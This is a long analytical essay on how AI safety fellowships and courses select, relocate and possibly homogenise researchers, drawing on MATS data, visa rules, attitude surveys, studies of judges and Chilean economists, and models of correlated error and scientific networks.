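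The skills score, however, depended partly on how close an applicant's experience was to the streams they had applied to. Research skill made up half of the score in the technical track, and MATS counted research in a distant area at 60% of its full value. If two applicants to a stream on deception had equal marks on everything, but one had studied deceptive AI models and the other had studied errors in Indonesian welfare software, the second could end up with a skills score a fifth lower. This is reasonable when a mentor needs someone who can start work at once, but it favours people who already work on the hubs' questions, wherever they live and however they rank the risks.

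Some selection for views is deliberate. MATS included the question because it wants fellows who work on AI safety "for the right reasons", and a staff memo argued for stricter filtering on motivation. The analysis recommends keeping the question as a low-effort way to screen applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a practical reason for such filters, since fellows who don't share a programme's mission may be less likely to stay in the field. The organisers of a fellowship with about 120 places want to give them to people who will use the training.

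The analysis has no named author and covers only one cohort on this question. It also doesn't give the reference ordering, so we can't tell whether a high score means agreement with the hubs or a more general understanding of AI. MATS's figures show that admission favoured people who ordered risks in a certain way, but the analysis doesn't separate applicants by country, so we can't tell whether this effect was stronger for people from Indonesia than for people from California.

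### How many have already followed the usual route

Having done more kinds of AI safety activity hardly helped applicants to MATS, although it ought to help if everyone followed the same sequence of programmes. The number of kinds an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, had an AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance. Years spent on the subject were a somewhat better predictor, at 0.597, but only a little over half of applicants gave a usable answer. MATS could not say whether particular courses helped, because a fault in the form mixed up the questions about courses and research programmes.

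*Where do AI safety fellows go?* also suggests that many people skip steps in the standard sequence. Its author looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine advanced programmes, including MATS and GovAI, on LinkedIn. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship first. At MATS the figure was 15.1%, and several of those fellows had done SPAR, ARENA or AI Safety Camp. The author concludes that fellowships mostly take people from outside the sequence.

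This counts against the idea that fellowships produce uniform views by passing the same people from one to the next. But the dataset covers only a third to a half of all alumni, and people often leave junior programmes off their profiles. If half of those who had done an earlier programme failed to list it, the true share would be about 25%, which is still a minority. A more serious limitation is that the dataset counts only fellowships, so a person who took BlueDot's course and then read LessWrong every evening for two years could appear in it as someone with no earlier programme. The figure therefore limits how much earlier fellowships can explain, but it doesn't measure the influence of courses and forums.

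Together with the risk scores, this also shows why a list of programmes on a résumé is a poor measure of what somebody thinks. Two people can start a fellowship with no previous programmes on their résumés, even though one has absorbed the field's reading on their own and the other knows almost none of it.

### Who will vouch for an applicant

References were more clearly linked with success than past programmes were. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of those who didn't. Part of this gap arises because many people who dropped out early never supplied references, but leaving them out raises the second figure only to about 9%. Applicants with a referee from university AI research did better than average, at 11.3%, while those with one from an industry other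 than AI did worse, at 4.4%.

A referee in the field might help an applicant because mentors trust the opinion of someone they know, or because the applicant learned a great deal by working with that person. It could also be that only good researchers get such work in the first place. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* follows 86 fellows from the previous cohort into the programme. Those with a referee at an AI safety organisation later received slightly higher ratings from their mentors, averaging 7.65 against 7.31. But in the smaller group for whom MATS also had reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee did not improve the prediction. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that one of the ratings' four parts is "mission alignment", so a fellow could lose marks for having different aims from the programme's, not only for weaker research.

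References matter again when fellows look for jobs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners and feared hiring the wrong person, so they most valued having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

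Relying on references puts a good student at the University of Indonesia at a disadvantage, since her professor's praise may mean nothing to a manager in Berkeley. She can partly solve this from home, because a SPAR mentor who meets her online every week can vouch for her work. But she first has to join a project the mentor has proposed. A mentor can write a strong reference for someone who disagrees with them about AI, but the two probably wouldn't have worked together if they had disagreed about which questions were worth studying. References therefore select for people who took up an established researcher's question, well before any employer asks about their opinions.

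### Who can move

Entry restrictions can keep people from taking up a hub fellowship. MATS brings foreign fellows to Berkeley on J-1 exchange visas. In December 2025 the US government expanded its travel ban to restrict travel fully or partly from 39 countries (O'Connell, 2026, *President Trump's expanded travel ban postpones enrollment for admitted students*). People from Zambia, Zimbabwe and Venezuela, among others, could no longer enter on J visas (University of Washington, 2025, *New additions to June 2025 entry ban effective January 1 2026*). In *Travel Ban Expansion Effective January 1, 2026*, MIT warned that citizens of listed countries who were already in the United States could stay but might not get back in if they left.

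Suppose a researcher in Lusaka wins a place at MATS under these rules. She could not go to Berkeley. She could go to London without visa help from MATS, or work remotely and miss most of the contacts that alumni value. Delays can also make people lose their places. O'Connell describes six students who missed a semester at the University of Portland because of visa backlogs. MATS is sometimes willing to let a fellow arrive late, but a six-week delay would take up half of a twelve-week programme.

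MATS lets a few exceptionally strong fellows with other responsibilities work half-time, but not if they need a J-1 visa to come to the United States. A parent from Surabaya who needs this visa therefore could not get the half-time arrangement in Berkeley that might be open to a parent from California.

Other programmes have different eligibility rules. For its fellowships starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic required fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and to have permission to work there, obtained without Anthropic's help. This excluded people with no right to work in any of the three countries, regardless of their ability or their views on AI. The fellowship matters because more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic.

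The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, is easier to reach because its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offers three-month work visas, a £12,000 stipend and help with travel. IAPS accepts remote fellows and can hire in many countries, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, although people who choose the Washington track say that getting to know other fellows in the office is one of the best parts. Impact Academy designed a fellowship for people anywhere in the world, but *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes a plan for them to work in person with partner organisations if they could get a visa.

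Visa rules select people by passport, but they may indirectly favour some views of AI. People who already have the right to work in Britain or the United States have often studied or worked there, and some will have encountered the hubs' ideas while doing so. If people with that right fill the places open to foreigners, a cohort could include a dozen nationalities but few people who formed their views far from a hub.

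Programmes could avoid some of these problems by moving closer to the people they want to reach, but Pivotal did the opposite when it moved its research fellowship from Switzerland to London. Someone asked publicly whether the gain in contacts was worth leaving mainland Europe, which had fewer such programmes. Pivotal replied that it moved mainly because Switzerland's network of people working on global catastrophic risks was small. In London, fellows could work among many such people, especially at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Access to mentors mattered less because fellows would mostly meet them online.

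Pivotal had also found that its fellowships didn't create the lasting community a new hub needs, because they ran for only part of the year and few people stayed on afterwards. It still saw value in spreading the field out and was considering other projects outside the hubs. Only the fellowship moved to London, and it was still there for its seventh cohort in early 2026, according to Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*.

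The programme's reasons are hard to fault from the fellows' point of view. But if every programme reasons this way, fellowships will move to where researchers already work, and new researchers will follow them. An EU citizen who could have worked in Switzerland fairly easily may now need permission from the British government.

Moving a programme away from the hubs doesn't necessarily let more people in. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that the fellowship in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in 100, a much lower rate than at MATS. The ten Cape Town fellows came from eight countries, but with so few places, the organisers could choose people who fitted the foundation's research agenda very closely. No published study compares the views of the applicants they accepted with those of the applicants they turned down.

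### Whether people from distant countries are more strongly selected

Entrants from far outside the hubs could agree with the hubs more than locals do, if the people most alarmed about advanced AI are the ones who persist. Joining is harder for someone in Surabaya than for someone in Berkeley. She has to study in a second language, give up her evenings, look for a mentor who has never met her and perhaps leave her family for months. People usually accept such difficulties only for something they care about a great deal. If she is only mildly curious, she will probably stop after a few articles, whereas someone equally curious in Berkeley can go to a talk on the way home from work.

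People from poorer countries may care less about the cause, though, and apply for the money or the career, since a stipend of $1,600 a week goes much further for someone who plans to take her savings home to Indonesia. Locals may have been selected too, since many people in Berkeley's AI safety offices moved there because they were worried about AI. And some barriers, such as a visa refusal, stop people regardless of how convinced they are.

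MATS's results can't show which of these arguments is right, and breaking them down by country could still mislead. The invented numbers below show why, using the average risk score on MATS's scale at three stages of entry.

| | People near a hub | People far from a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in AI safety | 60 | 60 |
| Applied to a fellowship | 65 | 80 |
| Ranked by mentors | 75 | 82 |

In this example, the score rises over the whole route by 22 points among people far from a hub and by 15 among people near one. Most of the selection of distant people happens before they apply, and MATS has no data on that stage. The fellowship's records would show a rise of only 2 points among distant people and 10 among locals, so someone who looked only at those records would wrongly conclude that the locals were more heavily selected.

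To learn how people rank AI risks before they do the reading, an introductory course would have to ask them when they first apply. BlueDot asked its 2022 applicants about their experience and career plans, so adding this question should be easy. Fellowships could then ask the same question and record where each applicant grew up and has lived since. That would distinguish a student who has never left Zambia from a Zambian who has spent ten years in London. MATS already compares results by gender and, less reliably, by race, and it has to know who needs a visa.

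Researchers would need the full rankings as well as the scores. Two people can both score 50 but differ from the reference ordering in opposite directions, one worrying more about governments and the other more about terrorists. A group with both kinds of people would have more varied views than a group who all differed from it in the same way, although the average score would be the same. Researchers would also have to compare applicants with similar skills, and track those who declined an offer or couldn't get a visa.

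Even then, one cohort would be too small for a comparison. If a third of the 189 people ranked for summer 2026 had grown up outside Europe and North America, there would be 63 of them, perhaps only one or two from most countries. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could probably compare broad regions after a few years if it kept asking the same question and scoring the answers the same way.

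## Whether people's views change after they join

People who join a hub fellowship may already hold the views common there, or they may change their minds after joining. If most of them moved in the same direction, the field would lose variety even if it recruited a mixed group. Nobody seems to have tracked the views of AI safety researchers from different countries over several years. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of fellows, students and effective altruists, and from research on other professions.

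### Persuasion, deference and pressure

Suppose Dewi thinks AGI is thirty years away when she applies for a fellowship, and a year later she says ten. She may have studied the arguments for the shorter timeline and found them convincing, which is persuasion. She may have trusted a forecaster who says ten without examining the arguments herself, which is deference. Or she may have noticed that people who say thirty get fewer introductions to employers, and started saying ten to fit in.

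A survey would record the same change each time. The causes differ in what Dewi would do next:

| Cause | A forecaster she respects switches to twenty years | She answers anonymously | She leaves the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | She switches only if the new reasons convince her | Ten | She keeps her view until she meets a better argument |
| Deference | She switches too | Ten | She keeps her view while she trusts the forecaster |
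| Pressure to fit in | She switches once the people around her do | Perhaps thirty | She drifts back towards thirty |

The causes mix, since someone who repeats an opinion to please colleagues may come to believe it. People are also poor judges of their own reasons. In a discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), one reader argued that people who hear technical reasons for a forecast often think the reasons persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. Another participant, Sam Clarke, admitted to doing this many times. People asked why they changed their minds will therefore probably overstate how much arguments persuaded them.

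Some people say openly that they defer to others. *Deference on AI timelines* surveyed 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022 about whom they relied on most for their views on when advanced AI will arrive. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a long forecast while at Open Philanthropy. One reader distrusted the first answer, thinking they might have named themselves too, even though they had picked up much of their opinion from a group they spent time with. They had heard second-hand about forecasts by Cotra and by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

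That survey was open to anyone and recorded opinions at only one time, so it can't show that anyone's opinion had changed. It does suggest how people who live far apart could come to think alike. Dewi can read Cotra's forecast in Surabaya and trust it as much as someone in Berkeley does. She would probably feel pressure to fit in only if she had colleagues, or at least people whose good opinion she wanted.

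### Surveys before and after a programme

In 2022, three summer fellowships on existential risk, at Stanford, in Switzerland and in Cambridge, England, asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of programmes lasting eight to ten weeks. At the start, fellows gave an average chance of about 80% that they would spend at least five years working on existential risk, and this had not measurably risen by the end. AI ranked first among the greatest threats to civilisation at both the start and the end, while climate change fell in the ranking.

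The average was already 80% at the start, so it could not rise much. The sample was also small, because most fellows did not complete all three surveys. Of 78 fellows, 50 completed the last one, and the organisers could match only 25 of those to answers from the start.

The Swiss programme is more informative because its organisers deliberately admitted some people who knew less about the subject. Its fellows began with clearly lower estimates of their chances of a career in the field, and their estimates changed more. Four fellows' estimates fell a lot, while another's rose more than anyone else's in the three programmes. Convergence would require people to move towards a common view, but these fellows moved in both directions. However, they were estimating their own careers, which depend on how much they enjoy research as well as on what they think about AI.

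About two-thirds of the fellows in a University of Chicago fellowship that summer were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Its organiser reported that fellows with no previous knowledge came to consider the work dramatically more important, but gave no figures and had used a different questionnaire. The contrast would make sense if people change their minds most when they first meet the arguments, long before they apply to a programme like MATS. In that case, a survey at the start of a hub fellowship would come too late to catch most of the change.

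Views shifted less during a 2025 summer course run by Leaf, which introduces students to ideas from effective altruism. Among the 119 students who completed the final survey, the average priority rating for risks from AI rose from 3.29 to 3.61, and the rating for preventing pandemics also rose. The rating for human rights fell from 4.14 to 3.92, and the rating for health and poverty in poorer countries fell from 3.95 to 3.77. The students had moved towards the priorities common in effective altruism, but on average they still rated human rights above AI. Individual answers varied widely, and there was no comparison group, so the news that summer or a wish to give the organisers the answers they seemed to want could account for some of the change.

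James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of an effective altruism conference in Melbourne before the event in September 2023 and again about six months later. They asked the same questions of a comparison group of people in the movement who had not attended, then subtracted that group's change from the attendees' change. This removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as news about AI.

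Fodor and Tidmarsh measured 20 outcomes, including the priority people gave to AI risk, and found no difference that they believed the conference had caused. Only the difference in donations was statistically significant, and they attributed it to a few large donors who give once a year. Attitudes barely changed in either group.

But only 78 people completed both surveys, and the attendees among them made up about 15% of everyone at the conference. Someone else later calculated that with so few people, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points, the average if one attendee in five moved up a step on the scale. About 200 people in each group would have raised that chance to 80%. The study makes it unlikely that a weekend conference transforms the average attendee, who is usually in the movement already. It doesn't rule out a modest shift, or a large one in a few people,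 and it is weak evidence about the effects of months in an office.

### What BlueDot and MATS have measured

BlueDot Impact has the best-known figures on the outcomes of an AI safety course, but they track jobs rather than views. BlueDot estimated that the number of people working on AI safety, among the 342 it accepted for its 2022 alignment course, had risen from 18 to 123 by early 2024. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in doing so, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

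Even the 20 may have changed jobs without changing their opinions. Someone who had worried about AI for years could have learned from the course that they could be paid to work on it. A participant could also have become convinced that AGI was near but stayed in the same job. To learn whether beliefs changed, BlueDot would have had to ask about them at both points. It could also have tracked the 108 applicants it rejected, since some of them presumably went into AI safety too. An evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

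MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Mentors and peers mattered most to them. 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same of their peers. One called "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" the best thing about the programme. Another described getting a better picture of the field by "osmosis", through seminars, peers, mentors and parties.

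Fellows who absorbed their mentors' opinions might give accounts like these, but absorbing a world-model can also mean learning facts. The first of these alumni gave their understanding of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. A fellow can learn from a mentor how a transformer works and still disagree with them about when AGI will arrive. The survey had no questions about opinions before and after the fellowship, and the alumni who replied may have been the ones who fitted in best. One who did not fit in called the experience slightly negative because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. If people like that leave, the remaining group will look more uniform without anyone having changed their mind.

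Conditions at MATS could put pressure on fellows to conform. After the main programme in 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension. According to MATS, they described the main programme as a time to learn "safety language and culture", and almost all who gave career plans hoped to join an existing safety organisation. There were few such jobs. Of 18 people who answered a follow-up about five months after the extension, three were unemployed. A fellow who needs a job from one of a dozen employers has good reason to keep an unpopular opinion quiet. However, MATS did not ask whether anyone had done so, and fellows said the extension gave them more freedom to choose their own direction.

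Distance probably weakens this pressure. In the three summer fellowships of 2022, fellows who worked entirely online finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about ten for those who spent at least some time together. Remote fellows also felt less part of the group. If Dewi did a SPAR project from home, she would have fewer friends to lose by disagreeing. But she would also have fewer people to help her find work, so her one mentor's opinion might matter more.

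### Why more engaged people worry more about AI

The largest surveys on this subject cover effective altruists, many of whom never work on AI safety, though the two communities overlap. The more involved people are in the movement, the more they tend to worry about AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as the top cause than non-members who were similar on the other traits recorded. In 2024, highly engaged people wanted 39% of the movement's resources to go to long-term causes, which include reducing catastrophic risks, while less engaged people wanted 30%.

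Highly engaged people could be more likely to prioritise AI even if involvement changed nobody's priorities. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 50 care most about AI and 50 about climate change. The movement offers more events and jobs to people interested in AI, so 40 of them become highly engaged, compared with 10 of those who care about climate change.

- Highly engaged: 40 for AI, 10 for climate change, so 80% put AI first.
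- Less engaged: 10 for AI, 40 for climate change, so 20% put AI first.

The gap between more and less engaged people in this example is 60 percentage points, even though everyone still gives the answer they gave on arrival. If half of the less engaged people in each camp then stopped answering surveys, the share of respondents who put AI first would rise from 50% to 60% without anyone changing their priorities.

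Comparing newcomers with veterans has a similar problem. Hurford and Barnett found that newcomers in the movement's 2015 survey favoured work on global poverty less than veterans did, but newcomers in 2017 favoured it more. Either survey alone could lead to the opposite conclusion from the other about whether membership makes people care more about poverty. The kind of people who join varies from year to year, so the difference between new and old members doesn't show how any of them changed.

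The 2019 survey gives better evidence, because respondents also said whether they had changed their main cause since joining. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had. Rethink Priorities reports that 54% of those who changed had moved towards the long-term future, which is about 23% of everyone who answered (0.42 × 0.54). Most people who chose the long-term future had previously put another cause first, while 84% of those who chose global poverty had never switched.

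So selection on entry can't be the whole explanation, at least among effective altruists, unless many of them misremember what they used to think. It is less clear why their views changed. AI made striking progress over those years, and some people might have become worried about it without joining a group. The survey also missed people who had left, some of whom may have done so because their priorities hadn't changed along with everyone else's.

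The 2024 survey also comes closest to comparing members by country. The analysts first found that people living outside the United States differed from Americans on several causes, including AI risk. On closer inspection, the differences came mostly from a few countries with unusual answers, such as India and the Philippines, and Americans were typical of most places. The analysts then dropped country from the main analysis. This fits the idea that members in most countries have similar priorities, though it can't show whether they became similar or started that way. India and the Philippines are interesting exceptions because both are in Asia, far from the hubs, but nobody has followed members there to see whether their answers change as they become more involved.

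### The dispute over student groups

Student groups in effective altruism are a common way to first hear about AI safety, and a former president of the group at Columbia University has accused them of groupthink. Three months after joining, the student went to a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat. Almost everyone they spoke to there said AI safety was the most important cause. The student knew too little to argue, had no time to read counterarguments, and went home convinced. Other members rewarded the new opinion socially. Several months later, after rereading criticisms of the movement, the student decided they had been duped. They now found that members expected reasons only from people who doubted the importance of AI safety.

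This account describes in detail both pressure and deference. The belief faded once the student was back home, as we would expect if pressure had produced it. But the student had also read the critics, so better arguments may have changed their mind. The retreat's arguments may also have been part of what persuaded them in the first place.

Their wider evidence is weaker. At the end of an introductory course that they led, two of the five participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, two named global health and one named climate change. The former president thought something had gone wrong because neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI. Critics replied that two out of five is hardly groupthink, and that nobody expects people to study climate science before they worry about the climate. One said it would be better to test whether the two could explain their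 reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard.

The former president suspected, however, that they were overestimating the influence of course leaders, and that people who became deeply involved mostly had a similar outlook to begin with. On the other side, one supporter of the movement admitted feeling social pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that they would think quite differently if they had found other friends. They also said that leading researchers are often much less certain than the mood around them suggests. If so, a newcomer who wants to fit in may end up more confident than the experts.

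Another person in the discussion had worked on intensive workshops in the same community, which used a similar atmosphere to make people open to new ideas. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but this person had never heard them steer participants towards working on AI. Retreats therefore don't have to push a conclusion, and what organisers choose to teach probably matters a good deal.

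### Judges who took an economics course

Studies of other professions have much larger samples. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) examines an intensive economics course that almost half of all US federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. The Manne Economics Institute, which ran it, was part of a movement to apply economic reasoning to law. Its courses were popular with judges of all backgrounds and often had more applicants than places. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, so they weren't selecting judges who already agreed with the movement.

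Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, so a judge who had always been conservative would not count as evidence that the course made judges conservative. The data covered every published opinion of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the district courts.

Ash and colleagues reported in a working paper that, after the course, judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. The judges also gave more conservative rulings in economic cases, enforced competition law less strictly, and imposed more and longer prison sentences. In an early version from 2017, Ash and colleagues estimated the difference in sentence length at about 20%, or ten months, after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion, though the final estimate may differ.

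The timing also suggests that the course caused the change. The Intercept (2018) quotes the researchers as finding a "sharp and sudden" rise in votes against labour and environmental agencies after judges attended. If the judges had already been drifting in that direction, the rise would probably have been gradual and begun before they attended.

Federal judges have their jobs for life, so they didn't need the institute's approval to stay employed. Career pressure is therefore an unlikely explanation, which leaves persuasion, deference to the teachers, or both. Some of the ideas also reached judges who never took the course. Ash and colleagues found that judges who had been randomly assigned to cases with course graduates later used more economic language. Fellows might pick up terms from the people they work beside in a similar way, but they could use those terms without agreeing with their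 colleagues' conclusions.

The study shows that a brief course can change experienced professionals, so it is harder to dismiss BlueDot's course as too short to matter. We can't infer the size of BlueDot's effect from the study, though, because the judges met in person and could apply what they learned to their next case, while Dewi joins a video call and goes back to writing payment software. Many people who take BlueDot's course also worry about AI before they start, and the reading includes several attacks on the field's methods.

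A three-month fellowship resembles the judges' course more closely, since fellows meet in person and use what they learn every day. Fellows also face pressures that judges with lifetime jobs didn't. But mentors choose fellows carefully, often for experience similar to the mentors' own, so fellows' views may have less room to change than those of judges who got in by applying early.

Researchers could copy one part of the judges' study without running a survey. Many fellows wrote papers or posts before their fellowship, and anyone could compare the topics and terms in them with those in the fellows' writing two years later. That would measure changes in what fellows study and how they write about it, but not in what they privately believe.

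### Foreign students and Chile's economists

People who return home after studying abroad can show whether ideas last. The economist Antonio Spilimbergo compared countries' levels of democracy with where their students had gone since the 1950s. Countries whose students had gone to democracies later tended to become more democratic, while foreign study elsewhere didn't have the same association. Where people study therefore seems to matter, not just the fact that they leave home.

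Spilimbergo's evidence is about countries, so it can't show that individual students changed their minds. Students who already liked democracy may have chosen to study in a democracy, and those who returned may have made a difference at home because of their skills or contacts. The comparison fits a hub fellowship better than an online course, since Dewi would take BlueDot's course without leaving Indonesia. But a student who spends four years in another country lives in a whole society, while a MATS fellow spends three months mostly among people in one field.

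From the mid-1950s, Chilean students went to the University of Chicago for graduate training in economics under an agreement between the university and the Catholic University of Chile. Many returned to teach at the Catholic University. After the military coup of 1973, some of them ran the government's economic policy and put into practice the free-market ideas they had learned.

Their opinions lasted long after Chicago, but that doesn't rule out pressure to fit in, because they went home as a group to a department where their colleagues had the same training. A Chilean who had returned alone to a department of socialists might have found it harder to keep the same ideas. The case also has no comparison group, and the two universities chose the students. Still, it suggests that someone who returns from Berkeley to a local group full of other former fellows will keep the hubs' views more easily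 than someone who returns to an ordinary office.

### A study at the admission cut-off

A course's organisers could test whether it changes people's views by comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. If the course admits everyone who scores 70 or more, people who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, and small accidents of marking decide which of them get a place. A difference in their views a year later would then be mostly due to the course. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

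BlueDot is better placed than MATS to compare applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off, because it scores large numbers of applicants against set criteria and turns many away. At MATS, the cut-off on the main score only decided which applications mentors would see, so even applicants just above it would rarely have got a place. Researchers could instead compare the last fellows admitted with the first applicants on the waiting list. These groups would be small, so several fellowships would have to pool their results over a few years.

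A randomised trial would give cleaner evidence than the cut-off design. But when someone proposed that MATS choose some of a round's participants by lottery, a MATS leader objected that mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, and that there is too little time to risk a weaker cohort. The cut-off design avoids these objections because programmes would admit the same people they would have admitted anyway.

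The study could run as follows:

1. Everyone who applies answers the same questions about when AGI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is and which dangers matter most. They also say where they grew up and where they live now. Outside researchers keep the answers from the people who decide on admission, so that applicants have no reason to give the expected ones.
2. The researchers ask people who already work in the hubs the same questions, to find out what the common views there actually are.
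3. A year later, the researchers question applicants from just above and just below the cut-off again, including those who have left the field.
4. They tell half the applicants, chosen by lot, that programme staff will see their second set of answers, and tell the other half that nobody at the programme will. Both statements would have to be true. If people agree with the hubs more when staff can see, some of the agreement is pressure.
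5. They ask people to name the best objection to their own view and the person they trust most on the subject. Someone who was persuaded should be able to do the first. If that trusted person later changes their mind in public, the researchers can check who follows.

Suppose the people just above the cut-off first expected AGI in 2045 on average, and a year later expect it in 2036. Those just below also started at 2045 and now expect it in 2041. The course would account for about five years of the nine-year shift, and news or independent reading for the other four.

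The average alone could hide convergence, though. If one person expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2055, the average is 2045. It is still 2045 if both later say 2045, but their disagreement has gone. The researchers would therefore also need to measure how far apart people's answers are, and whether each person has moved closer to the hubs. They would have to do this for each region separately, to get results like these:

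| Result after a year | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Admitted applicants move towards the hubs' views in every region, and rejected ones don't | The course causes convergence |
| Both groups move equally | News, forums or reading on their own moved them |
| Neither group moves, and both started close to the hubs | Selection happened before they applied |
| Admitted applicants name the same problems but disagree about them as much as before | The course gives people common questions and leaves room for different answers |
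| Admitted applicants far from the hubs keep priorities of their own, while those nearby converge | Local experience or distance protects variety |

The second result would be hard to interpret, because BlueDot's reading list is free and a determined applicant may work through it after being rejected. The comparison would then show the effect of the discussions, the facilitator and the contacts, but not of the reading. Asking rejected applicants what they had read would help, although those who read the most would probably have been the most worried already.

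The study would need far more people than the one in Melbourne. Fodor and Tidmarsh lost about 42% of their respondents between the two surveys, even though they offered a sticker and a A$50 donation to charity. To finish with 200 people in each group, a study with the same losses would have to start with about 345 in each, or 690 in all. Comparing three regions would take about 2,070 people, all close to the cut-off, and a cut-off design usually requires even more. BlueDot would have to collect answers over several rounds. But the questions would take applicants only a few minutes, and the Melbourne survey cost about A$4,000 and took about 100 hours of work.

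## Whether thinking alike makes a research field more often wrong

If AI safety researchers around the world held much the same views, this would do little harm as long as the views were right. But their agreement could make a mistake harder to find. No study seems to have tested this on AI safety researchers, so the evidence comes from statistics, computer simulations of scientists, and experiments in which students and data scientists solved puzzles together.

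### How many independent opinions a field has

If 100 people each guess the year AGI will arrive, some will guess too early and others too late, and many of these errors will cancel out in the average. The errors cancel much less if everyone started from the same forecast. If that forecast is ten years too early, most of the guesses and their average will be too early as well. This is called correlated error, the tendency of people to be wrong in the same direction because they share sources or assumptions.

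A short calculation shows what it costs. Let v be the variance of each person's error, a measure of how large the error tends to be, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. At r = 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. The average of n people's answers then has an error with variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v / n. So n people with correlated errors are worth only as much as this number of independent people:

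n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two people's errors is r = 0.3, the average opinion of 100 people is only as accurate as that of 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent people. For a thousand people the figure is still about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1 / 0.3. A field that grows tenfold by recruiting more people with the same blind spots therefore becomes barely more accurate, at least when it averages opinions.

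Adding researchers from new countries helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 50 researchers live in one country and 50 in another, and the errors of any two people in the same country have a correlation of 0.3. If errors in the two countries are unrelated, the 100 researchers are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones, nearly twice as many as if they all lived in one country. If the correlation between the countries is 0.25, they are equivalent to only 3.5. The table extends the calculation to ten countries.

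| How 100 researchers are spread | Correlation between countries: 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, 50 in each | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Ten countries, 10 in each | 27.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 |

In the right-hand column, the total would stay below 4 even with a hundred countries. In the left-hand column, spreading the same people over ten countries makes them worth about eight times as much as in one. Geographic spread can therefore be very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured for AI safety.

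Surveys of what researchers believe can't measure r, because r is the correlation between their errors, not their opinions. If everyone in the field correctly agrees that AI systems will exploit flaws in how developers score them, there is no error to correlate. The leaders at the February 2026 summit gave similar dates for AGI, but we can't tell whether they share a mistake until those dates arrive.

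Shared reading may also make each person's errors smaller. Suppose newcomers' errors start out independent, and a course halves the typical error (which cuts the variance to a quarter) but raises the correlation to 0.3. The average of three graduates' estimates is then more accurate than that of three people who never took the course. With 11 people in each group the two averages are equally accurate, and in larger groups the untaught people do better. But if the newcomers' errors already had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all followed the same news, the course would make the average more accurate for a group of any size. So a critic who says that the shared reading list makes the field less accurate has to assume that newcomers would otherwise have made quite different mistakes from one another.

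### Four doctors and a new treatment

Researchers usually settle a question by running experiments rather than averaging opinions, but their opinions affect which experiments they run. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) uses a model from economics to study what happens when researchers also share their results.

Zollman starts with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who can use an old treatment that everyone understands or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so C and D try the new one while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results. Each result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

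All four update by Bayes' rule, so they multiply their odds by 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3, for each discouraging result they see. D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of about 1.94 to 1. After both results, D's odds are 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. If D had seen only one result, the probability would have been 0.56.

| Researcher | Probability at the start that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
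|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone shares results, all four end up below 0.5 and go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The two discouraging results that cause this have a 16% chance of occurring together (0.4 × 0.4). If D hadn't heard about C's result, D would have kept testing the new treatment and might have found that it works. But A and B would still have needed to hear from D eventually, since they would never have tested it themselves.

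Zollman then simulated larger groups:

1. The computer makes the new method better and gives each researcher a random initial belief about it.
2. Each researcher uses the method they currently think is better.
3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours, the people they are in contact with, and updates by Bayes' rule.
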